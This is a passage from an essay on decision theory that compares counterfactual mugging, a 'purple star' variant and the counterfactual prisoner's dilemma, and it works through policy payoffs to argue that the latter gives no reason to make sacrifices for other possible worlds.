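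The evidential version has its own difficulty, because if the star is purple, you don't exist and can't follow a strategy. Meacham sketches a broader theory, meant to help different people coordinate, in which a single plan assigns a strategy to every possible agent. If those agents include ones who never exist, the plan also covers the mind whose choice Omega predicted, and the theory can still recommend (B).

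This is limited support for (B). Meacham says that theories like these look more attractive once we give up the excuse about binding, not that they are correct. He admits that they have strange results. For example, they imply that an alcoholic who expects to drink at a bar should go anyway, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. He also thinks a cohesive theory is justified only so far as it gives intuitively correct advice. By this standard, if destroying humanity under an ordinary star seems plainly wrong to you, you have a reason to reject the version that recommends it.

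### When paying makes you richer either way

Chris Leong and a LessWrong user called cousin_it independently proposed a game, usually called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, in which people who refuse to pay do lose something in the actual world. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if you would have paid after the other result. This is the symmetrical mugging in which two counterparts could bargain.

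| Your policy | You receive on heads | You receive on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Pay on neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Those who always pay do better than those who never pay whichever way the coin lands, so it no longer matters which worlds you count. According to LessWrong, supporters of the example think it shows that we should consider what would have happened in other worlds as well as our own.

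You can make the coin case resemble the star case by having Omega toss the coin a million years ago and turn Alpha Centauri purple on tails. You have always known that the star is ordinary. Omega asks you for $100 and will give you $10,000 if it predicts that someone with your way of thinking, raised under a purple star, would also have paid.

If you treat the other person's answer as fixed, you keep your $100. But someone who reasons as you do would also refuse under a purple star, so Omega gives you nothing. If you realize that your answer and theirs will match, you pay and gain $9,900. You could have worked this out at any time in your life, so even by the 2010 argument, you had a reason to become someone who pays.

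The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma doesn't give you a reason to choose (B). You pay in that case because what you would have done under a purple star affects how much money you get under the actual one, so you can pay without caring what happens in the other world. In the original mugging and the star case, what you would have done in the other world doesn't affect how much you get in this one. You can therefore consistently pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, refuse in the mugging and choose (A) in the star case.

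A supporter might answer that the example relies too much on the two requests being identical. If Omega asks for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, agreeing to one request no longer guarantees that you would agree to the other, so perhaps you have to evaluate whole policies after all. But both sums are tiny next to $10,000, and the same reasoning applies to both.

The two answers differ only if one of the payments is larger than the prize. If Omega asks for $10,500 on tails, someone who always pays gets $9,900 on heads and loses $500 on tails, an average of $4,700. Someone who cares only about the actual world won't pay $10,500 on tails for a $10,000 prize, so Omega foresees this on heads and gives her nothing. She then has no reason to pay $100 on heads either, so she ends up with $0 whichever way the coin lands. She would do better on average by always paying, and better still by paying only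 on heads, which loses $100 on heads and gains $10,000 on tails, an average of $4,950. But both policies accept a loss on one side of the coin for a gain on the other, and the example supports that kind of sacrifice no better than the original mugging did.

If you are unsure which game you are in, you may have a reason to pay even if you care only about the actual world. If there is more than a 1% chance that Omega is playing the symmetrical version, the chance of $10,000 is worth more than the $100. This uncertainty may be part of why paying in the original mugging appeals to people who can't say what they get for it. In the star case, Omega tells you the rules and never lies, so you can't hope for a hidden prize.

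The star case would be like the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma only if Omega asked for a sacrifice under both stars. For example, Omega might ask you to give up one city, and save everyone else only if it predicts that you would also have given up a city under a purple star. People who would agree under either star would then save almost everyone they know. But in Fallenstein's story, Omega never asks anything of the people under the purple star, and nothing they could do would save anyone here.
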